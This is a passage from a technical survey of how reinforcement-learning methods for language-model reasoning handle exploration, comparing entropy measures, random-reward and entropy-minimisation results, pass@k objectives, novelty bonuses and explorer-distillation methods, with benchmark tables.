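Some entropy also comes from mistakes. The same paper compared correct and incorrect responses to the same questions for 12 models, with 40 to 57 questions per model. Incorrect responses had higher token entropy for all 12 models, and the difference was clear for 10. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a related objection to both standard measures. A policy can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible words that lead to invalid reasoning. Whole-response entropy counts valid and invalid texts alike, and vastly more texts are invalid.

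### Six training methods compared

The most direct test of entropy as a gauge of exploration is whether methods that keep more entropy produce better models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares six methods by training Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on the same 8,000 problems. The methods are GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO. EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to entropy, and GTPO limits the entropy that updates from incorrect responses can add.

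The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and pass@64 on MATH500. "Methods kept" is the effective number of solution methods after training, $e^{H(Z\mid\text{correct})}$, as a percentage of the number before training. For example, if a policy's correct solutions are split evenly between two methods before training and 90–10 afterward, the effective number falls from 2 to 1.38, so the policy keeps 69%.

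| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B methods kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 92.8% | 100% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 28.6% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
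| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Accuracy did not follow entropy. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy but ended with some of the lowest entropy. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training, yet it ranked fifth of six in accuracy at 3B and first at 7B. Some of this change in ranking is probably noise, since each method had one run per model size and several benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions.

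GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, and its accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. But it had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest solution methods at both model sizes. Training had narrowed the range of solutions, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. Low entropy does not reliably predict this narrowing, because Clip-Cov's 3B model kept 96% of its methods.

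In the Clip-Cov run on the 7B model, MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% by step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) Responses had begun to reach the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of this failure, most updates contained no differences in reward to learn from, which probably left the policy little chance to recover. Response length and the share of finished answers were much more direct signs of the failure than entropy.

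### Random rewards and deliberate certainty

Training seems to improve reasoning both when the reward contains nothing to exploit and when the objective deliberately suppresses exploration. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues start from these two results, which are hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of entropy.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they used true rewards.

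In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model without rewards, using a single problem without its answer. They trained it for ten steps to lower the token entropy of its responses, and its MATH500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reported gains without labelled data from fine-tuning, from reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward, and from an adjustment at answering time that leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

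Entropy minimisation can help only if the model already favours the correct answer. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time, concentrating all its probability on that answer brings its accuracy to 100% if the answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong. Gao and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. Average accuracy peaked at about step 10, then declined while entropy kept falling. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, improved only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and a model that had already been through reinforcement learning dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%. Scores could also differ by a factor of two when only the random seed changed.

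Random rewards are harder to explain, because on average they don't favour correct responses over incorrect ones. Shao and colleagues pointed to the upper clip's bias towards likely tokens, which could strengthen useful behaviours learned in pretraining even when the reward is random.

Chen and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping cannot be the main source of the gains. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. This second argument is weaker because, with random rewards, the ordinary signal is noise that averages to zero, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of updates.

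Clipping did have a clear effect on entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy here, since random advantages are unrelated to probability. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the next-order term. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy from an unclipped update is proportional to $-\Phi$, where

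$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\,\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls on average if $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises if $\beta$ is outside that range. A random change in either direction makes an evenly balanced policy less balanced, whereas a policy with $\beta = 0.95$ can become much less certain but only slightly more certain. When Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions, $\beta$ was outside the range for 358 of the questions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

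Accuracy sometimes improved while entropy fell and sometimes while it rose. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with clipping on a harder set of past AIME problems, its entropy fell while its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no direct causal link to performance. Their runs support only the narrower claim that the direction in which entropy moves does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls. They also say that becoming more certain can help a strong model on easy problems and hurt a weak one on hard problems, so entropy may still matter in combination with which responses the policy already makes likely.

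Their explanation for the gains is a reward-misalignment model. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, true rewards would give the correct ones a combined advantage of $n(G-n)/G$. Coin-flip rewards give them zero on average. The shortfall $\Delta$, which Chen and colleagues call damage, therefore has

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}\qquad \text{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

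With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards therefore do less expected damage to a strong model, so its accuracy should fluctuate less. In the experiments, models that started near 70% accuracy did have smoother curves than those that started near 50%.

However, the formula is symmetric, so a model with only 2 correct rollouts out of 16 also has an expected damage of 1.75. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. Their theoretical model helps explain which policies withstand random rewards, but it doesn't explain why any of them improve, because it includes no average push towards correct answers.

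### Contaminated tests and low baselines

The gains may also come less from reasoning than they appear to. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included common benchmarks, among them MATH500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond the base model. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that after training on spurious rewards, middle layers (18 to 20) trigger recall of memorised solutions and later layers adapt to the recalled material.

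Chen and colleagues reply that the effect extends beyond the Qwen-Math models. They report gains for QwQ-32B and for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. The Llama result would be stronger evidence if the paper were consistent about contamination. In one passage they write that this model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH500, but in another they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated.

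Newer evidence makes it unlikely that contamination is the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint was from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Both checkpoints received the same number of lucky rewards, so the misalignment model cannot explain the difference between them.

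Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, a slightly later checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. Some runs probably happened to strengthen a way of responding that the model already had, since a model can hardly learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards.

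Some of the reported improvement may come from understated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that reward a model's own confidence, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations do. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested base model. Better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the same gains without training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that its Qwen-Math models started at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions.

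The choice of algorithm also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left accuracy flat under two simpler policy-gradient methods, RLOO and REBEL, but raised or lowered it considerably under PPO and GRPO. Chen and colleagues object that those experiments used shorter responses, smaller batches and a learning rate one fifth as high. But PPO does not always improve a model when rewards are noisy. In a study summarised by Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 even though the rewards were wrong for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when they were wrong for half.

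Random rewards and entropy minimisation can therefore bring out abilities that a model already has, at least in some models and settings. Gains from either method don't show that the policy found new solutions, so they are weak evidence about whether discovery requires exploration.

### When entropy rises too far

Entropy explosion is the opposite failure to collapse. Entropy keeps rising until the policy gives noticeable probability to tokens that make no sense, and its responses lose coherence. This harm can be hard to see in the average entropy. A policy that chooses evenly between two tokens at one position in five, and is certain at the rest, has an average token entropy of 0.14. A policy that is 99% certain at every position, but spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens, has nearly the same average, 0.15. The first policy may write good solutions, but the second has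 only about a 0.004% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an unsuitable one.

Chen and colleagues observed one such breakdown when they trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B with random rewards and no clipping. In the first 100 steps, the model gained 11 points on MATH500 and reached 76.6%. Its gradients then exploded at about step 150, and accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers explain that without clipping, the optimiser can take oversized steps that make the policy far too random. Entropy was rising before the breakdown, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for healthy exploration.

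### Where the uncertainty lies

Extra randomness does less harm at some token positions than at others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. It was below 0.01 nats at just over half of them and above 0.672 nats at a fifth. The high-entropy positions often held words that steer the argument, while the low-entropy ones held word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Raising the temperature only at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it only at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

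Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks and tested whether a policy could learn from them alone. They trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch:

| Base model | Average over six benchmarks, all tokens | Average, top 20% only | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
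| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the 8B model much worse. The method also beat ordinary DAPO on Llama-3.1-8B, but both scored so low on the AIME that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

Most tokens contribute little partly because their gradients are small. Where entropy is below 0.01, the top token has a probability of at least 99.8%. The policy gradient with respect to a sampled token's own logit is proportional to $1-\pi$, which is at most 0.002 for that top token and 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely. This explains why dropping low-entropy tokens does no harm, but not why it helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it improved exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher when they trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than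 on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens.

A position can have high entropy without being a real fork. An even choice between "since" and "because" has an entropy of 0.693, above the 0.672 threshold, but the argument may continue the same way after either word. The finding still shows why a uniform entropy bonus can backfire. The bonus also adds randomness in the middle of words and formulas, where there is usually only one good continuation.

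### Measuring hidden states instead of tokens

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, argue that the trade-off may be an artefact of measuring at the token level. If exploration means an uncertain next token and exploitation means a certain one, then more of one is less of the other by definition. This definition would not count the searcher in the Countdown example as exploring, even though it tries several equations, because its next token is never uncertain.

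They measure hidden states instead, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token. The vectors of a response form a matrix, whose singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how strongly the vectors spread in each independent direction. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in use:

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

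The effective rank is 3 when three directions have equal shares and 1.12 when their shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues measure exploration by effective rank and exploitation by its velocity, the rate at which it changes as the response proceeds. They interpret velocity as the speed of gaining information. The two measures varied independently in responses from a 7B reasoning model. Acceleration, the change in velocity, distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones more consistently than either measure did.

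Their training method, VERL, adds a term based on these measures to the advantage. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The largest gain was 21.4 points, on questions from China's 2024 university entrance exam. *ReLaX* also uses hidden states to guide training, although it accepts that raising token entropy promotes early exploration.

Improving both pass@1 and pass@k shows that better training can ease the trade-off. The trade-off remains, though, because a rollout used on a familiar method is unavailable for an unfamiliar one, even if the two measures are independent. Effective rank is also biased by length, since it cannot exceed the number of tokens and a longer response can therefore reach a higher value. The effective rank of one response also cannot show whether the next attempt will use a different method.

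### What entropy is still good for

Entropy is most useful for comparing a run with its own past. If the prompts and sampling temperature stay the same, a sudden change in entropy means that the policy has changed, and detecting it takes no extra sampling. A fall towards zero is a reason to measure pass@k and count solution methods before continuing. Such a fall would have been a valid warning for GTPO but a false alarm for Clip-Cov's 3B model. A steep rise is a reason to read some responses and check the size of the updates.

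Entropy can also mark where in a response the outcome is still open. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) resampled continuations from high- and low-entropy passages in responses by two Qwen3 base models. Successes with high-entropy passages were harder to repeat, while failures with such passages still had alternatives. In *ERR+* (2026), entropy fell more sharply during correct responses than during incorrect ones.

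*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) used entropy to look for mistakes in failed attempts at command-line tasks. Of the passages that annotators blamed for a failure, 72% were above the 80th percentile of entropy for that attempt, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. Using entropy to improve training proved harder. In a mathematics experiment, using it to choose which tokens in failed responses to penalise raised the best average accuracy from 37.1% to 37.9%, but the advantage had disappeared by step 4,000.

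## Methods that keep separate attempts varied

Most methods for preserving variety keep the cycle of sampling, checking and updating but change one part of it, such as the update, the reward, the objective, or the choice of which model explores.

### Changing the update

An entropy bonus adds $\beta H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's token entropy, and its effect depends heavily on the weight $\beta$. A policy can get a large bonus by spreading a little probability over thousands of unsuitable tokens. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, while 0.01 made it rise uncontrollably. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than their other runs. A penalty for drifting from a reference model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

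An adaptive coefficient changes the weight of the entropy bonus during the run. Jin and colleagues' bonus, which switches on only when entropy falls below a target, prevented collapse without lowering accuracy. But someone still has to choose the target, and Cui and colleagues regard the best level of entropy as an open question. The bonus also raises the probability of unsuitable tokens while it is on.

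Clip-higher, which DAPO introduced, adds no entropy term. It gives the clipping rule separate lower and upper caps:

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The usual caps are 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases. If a token in a correct response hit the upper cap in every batch, its probability would take 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 if both caps were 0.2.

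Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain only the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, which drives entropy down. Cui and colleagues score each token $y_i$ in a batch by

$$\text{Cov}(y_i)=\bigl(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\bigr)\bigl(A(y_i)-\bar{A}\bigr)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks 0.02% of the tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens (0.2% at 7B and 0.02% at 32B) and penalises any change in the policy at those positions.

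The extreme scores mostly come from unlikely tokens in incorrect responses, for which both factors are negative. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so for a likely token the first factor is at most the average surprise per token. If that average is 0.37 nats, the largest GRPO advantage in a group of eight (2.65) gives a score of only 0.98. Clip-Cov therefore mainly keeps the update from making unlikely tokens even less likely.

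Cui and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models with seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 84.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 84.6% |

KL-Cov gained 2.0 points over GRPO at 7B and 6.4 at 32B. Clip-higher helped early in training but then became unstable, and its accuracy levelled off and declined. The two covariance methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, are too close to rank at 7B. The printed averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores, which put Clip-Cov ahead (41.7% against 41.1%). The ranking also doesn't carry over reliably to other settings, since KL-Cov came fifth of six in accuracy in the 3B comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

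Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), the method that *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* proposes, treats uncertainty differently in correct and incorrect responses. It multiplies the advantage at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\kappa s h_t}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}e^{\kappa s h_u}}$$

where $h_t$ is the token's entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1, $T$ is the response's length and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The sign $s$ is +1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. In correct responses, the update therefore concentrates on uncertain choices, which the policy might not repeat. In incorrect responses, it concentrates on confident ones and largely spares the positions where another continuation might have worked.

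### Rewarding novelty

A bonus in the reward can target a specific kind of variety, but GRPO cancels any bonus that all rollouts in a group share. If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, a shared bonus of 0.5 raises their mean from 0.25 to 0.75 and leaves every advantage unchanged. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, therefore give each rollout its own credit, equal to its average distance from the others:

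$$c_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(z_i,z_j)$$

The vector $z_i$ describes whatever the developers want to vary, such as the places that a household agent visits. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this credit raised the location diversity of successful attempts from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Varying the types of action instead lowered the success rate to 86.8%. But using another measure of diversity more than doubled the variety of actions without lowering the success rate.

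When users restricted which locations agents could visit, the agents trained for diversity completed 8.3 percentage points more tasks within the rules than the baseline. Their success rate was also 7.5 points higher when something in the environment changed. The method needs a good description of behaviour, which is easier to write for a household robot than for a mathematical argument.

In mathematics, the final answer can serve as a rough description. Counting visits to whole responses fails because almost no text repeats, but Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even with many samples their base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. This makes a UCB-style bonus practical:

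$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

Here $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the policy has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. An answer earns a bonus of 1 on its first appearance, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. The bonus doesn't update the answer's own tokens, so the policy cannot simply attach a strange answer to familiar reasoning.

This plain bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect this is because the policy kept returning to wrong answers. A gambler can learn more about a little-tried slot-machine arm by pulling it again, because its payout is random. But the checker always gives the same answer the same score, so repeating an answer that scored 0 reveals nothing new about it.

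They solve this by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the adjusted bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero at the fourth and negative afterwards. If every rollout in a group is correct, they switch it off so that it doesn't discourage a correct answer for being common. They also tested a bonus that penalises repeated answers within the latest batch, which targets variety in the finished model more directly.

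In averages over three runs, both versions had higher pass@$k$ than GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B at nearly every $k$ from 1 to 32, early and late in training. The main exception was Qwen's early pass@1 with the constant baseline. But final answers are a crude measure of exploration, because two different methods that reach the same number count as one, and a proof or program has no short answer to count.

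A bonus based on hidden states can distinguish methods that share an answer. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026) developed such a bonus in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, and Punjwani and Goldblum adapted it as follows:

$$b=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Sigma=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

The vector $\phi$ is the average of the model's final-layer hidden states over a response, scaled to length 1. The sum runs over earlier correct responses. If there are 99 of these and their vectors all point in the same direction as the new one's, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. If the new response's vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the bonus is 1. The formula therefore works like a visit count that also counts similar responses.

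A novelty bonus can still harm a model. Punjwani and Goldblum added random network distillation on hidden states to DAPO's reward. They gave the bonus only to correct rollouts, because otherwise a policy could earn it by writing novel nonsense, which made training unstable. On Qwen3-1.7B, word-level variety increased, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 45.6% to 45.1%. The trained model also scored lower than the starting model on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. A mathematics reward cannot correct these losses because it doesn't measure those abilities.

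### Training for pass@k

Developers can use pass@k as an objective without defining novelty. It favours hard problems because extra attempts help little on problems that a policy already solves often. Raising a problem's success rate from 2% to 3% raises its pass@8 from 14.9% to 21.6%, a gain of 6.7 points. Raising the success rate from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 points. Ordinary accuracy rises by one point in both cases.

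Matrenok and colleagues worked out where this weighting should lead. They consider a policy that maximises pass@k minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference model. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy solves it with probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}{\beta}\right)$$

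With $\beta=0.5$, the solutions for three problems are:

| Success rate of the reference model | Best policy for pass@1 | Best policy for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 96.7% | 80.9% |

The pass@4 objective hardly changes results on the easy problem and improves them most on the hardest one. Across the three problems, average pass@4 is 84.6% with this objective and 72.0% with the ordinary one, while average pass@1 is slightly lower (48.3% against 49.6%). These figures depend on the assumptions that training reaches the best policy and that each problem's success rate can change independently.

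The same formula makes it possible to train for pass@k with less computation. An ordinary algorithm reaches the same best policy if it multiplies the reward for a correct response by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$. KAPPO, Matrenok and colleagues' version, estimates $p_{\text{ref}}$ once from stored responses and then needs as few as one new response per prompt. An earlier method, PKPO, needs at least $k$. KAPPO matched PKPO on difficult MATH problems, and preparing the estimates added at most 5% to training time.

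On the 2026 AIME, models trained with $k>1$ typically gained less in pass@1 than ordinarily trained models but overtook them when allowed more attempts. The multiplier cannot simply be added to standard GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor.

In a real model, all problems share the same parameters, so the loss in pass@1 can be larger than the formula suggests. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to conflicts between problems. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 6% but lowers it on an easy one from 80% to 78%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point. Under pass@4, however, the hard problem has a weight of $4\times 0.95^3\approx 3.43$ and the easy one $4\times 0.2^3=0.032$. Average pass@4 rises by about 1.7 points, so the pass@4 objective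 favours the update.

Barakat and colleagues cite code-generation experiments by Walder and Karkhanis in which pass@1 fell as pass@k rose. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead reports that the benefits of pass@k training can carry over to pass@1. The two findings are compatible, since pass@k training lowers pass@1 only if updates for the hard problems damage performance on the rest.

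Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor objective. For a single problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so it adds no new direction of search. The estimated gradient is zero when no sampled response is correct, however large the multiplier, and the multiplier is close to zero when the policy nearly always succeeds.

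Pass@k also does not reward a second way of solving the same problem. If a policy solves a problem 99% of the time with one method, a new method can raise pass@k by at most one percentage point.

Yu's objection is right about discovery within a problem, because training for pass@k gives no learning signal when a group has no correct response. Ordinary GRPO has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer it. The claim that pass@k offers no distinct training signal holds for a single problem but not across many. Barakat and colleagues show that reweighting problems can change the direction of the overall update and can even lower pass@1. Training for pass@k is therefore best understood as a way to direct effort towards hard problems that the policy occasionally solves.

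### Scoring whole sets of responses

Under pass@k, an incorrect response never gets a positive advantage, even if it tries a promising new approach. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, change this by scoring a set of $n$ responses for accuracy and variety together:

$$f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y_i)\right)\times\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

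A second language model, the judge, groups the rollouts for each prompt by strategy. The algorithm then forms sets of $n$ rollouts, scores each set and subtracts the average score from each set's score. A rollout's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. The judge groups the rollouts only once, so even scoring all 70 sets of four from eight rollouts takes little extra compute.

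Suppose three of four rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, and the fourth tries another strategy and fails. With sets of three, Poly-EPO scores the set of correct rollouts $1\times 1/3\approx 0.33$ and each of the other three sets $2/3\times 2/3\approx 0.44$. The average is 0.417, so the failed rollout gets an advantage of +0.028 and each correct one gets −0.009. GRPO would give the failed rollout −1.73 and each correct one +0.58. Poly-EPO encourages the failed rollout because it makes the sets more varied.

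The update depends heavily on how the judge classifies the rollouts. If the judge wrongly assigned the failed rollout to the same strategy as the others, that rollout's advantage would be −0.028. If the judge classified a mere change of wording as a new strategy, the update would reinforce an ordinary mistake.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems with Poly-EPO, with GRPO, and with GRPO plus a bonus based on the same judge's groups. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets. In some tests, the untrained model was ahead of the models trained with the other two methods by 32 attempts. An answer checker determines pass@k, so these results don't depend on the judge's measure of variety.

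The number of strategies among correct rollouts fell after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed flat with the bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. This evidence is less independent, because the same model counted the strategies and made the groupings that determined Poly-EPO's reward. The researchers also compared the responses' text directly and found that Poly-EPO's responses diverged from one another earlier in the text. This is a promising sign, because Zhou and Li had found that training narrows variety mostly at the start of a response.

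A weighted bonus stops reinforcing diverse but incorrect responses as the policy improves, which helps explain the difference. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the bonus has weight $\lambda$, an incorrect response gets a positive advantage only if its diversity score exceeds the average by more than $p/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a success rate of 60%, the score would have to exceed the average by more than 1.2, which is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1. Poly-EPO can still reinforce such responses because they share credit with the correct responses in their sets.

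### Giving exploration to another model

Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), which Punjwani and Goldblum introduced in October 2026, trains a separate explorer so that the final model never receives a novelty bonus. Each round has four steps:

1. Train one or more explorers from the current model, with a novelty bonus for correct responses.
2. Discard responses that are incorrect, too long or stuck in a loop.
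3. Keep the shortest remaining response to each problem, up to 500 in total, and train the student to imitate them.
4. Train the student by reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness alone.

The student becomes the starting model for the next round. The weight of the novelty bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds, so exploration is strongest early.

The table compares methods on five mathematics benchmarks. All had 300 reinforcement learning updates except the longer DAPO run. ExpDis split its 300 into 200 for explorers and 100 for students.

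| Training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@64 | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% | 61.1% | 79.9% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 81.1% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% | 66.5% | 87.6% |

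On Mistral's Ministral-3-3B, pass@64 was 72.6% with several rounds of ExpDis and 60.1% with DAPO. In these experiments, applying the novelty signal to the final model lowered accuracy, while applying the same signal to an explorer coincided with an improvement.

The improvement depends on both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the full single-round method reached 52.8% with Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the filter lowered this to 49.8%, and removing the final reinforcement learning instead gave a score no higher than that. Both results are slightly below DAPO's 50.1%. The choice of bonus mattered less, since replacing random network distillation with the elliptical bonus lowered average accuracy only from 48.9% to 48.1%, still well above DAPO.

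Even with a separate explorer, too much exploration can harm the student. With a bonus weight of 2, the explorer averaged 23.6 distinct answers per AIME problem, but its student averaged only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model's 8.9. Adding explorers or rounds also stopped helping after about three explorers and four rounds, because each one received a smaller share of the fixed budget.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the explorer's novelty bonus. The student imitates short, correct solutions, which could help by itself, and its reinforcement learning uses a fifth of DAPO's learning rate. Training an explorer without the bonus, but with the same filter and learning rates, would separate these effects.

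### Comparisons on the same models

The clearest comparison of methods that use entropy to reweight updates comes from *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. Besides EAPO and GRPO, it includes EntropyAdv, which adds an entropy bonus to the advantage, and HAPO, which gives uncertain tokens more weight in correct and incorrect responses alike. The 80/20 method is Wang and colleagues' training on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

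| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base pass@32 | Qwen3-8B-Base accuracy | Qwen3-8B-Base pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| GRPO | 24.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
| EntropyAdv | 25.4% | 53.4% | 27.3% | 52.9% |
| HAPO | 24.0% | 50.6% | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| 80/20 | 24.5% | 51.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| EAPO | 31.0% | 61.3% | 34.0% | 65.6% |

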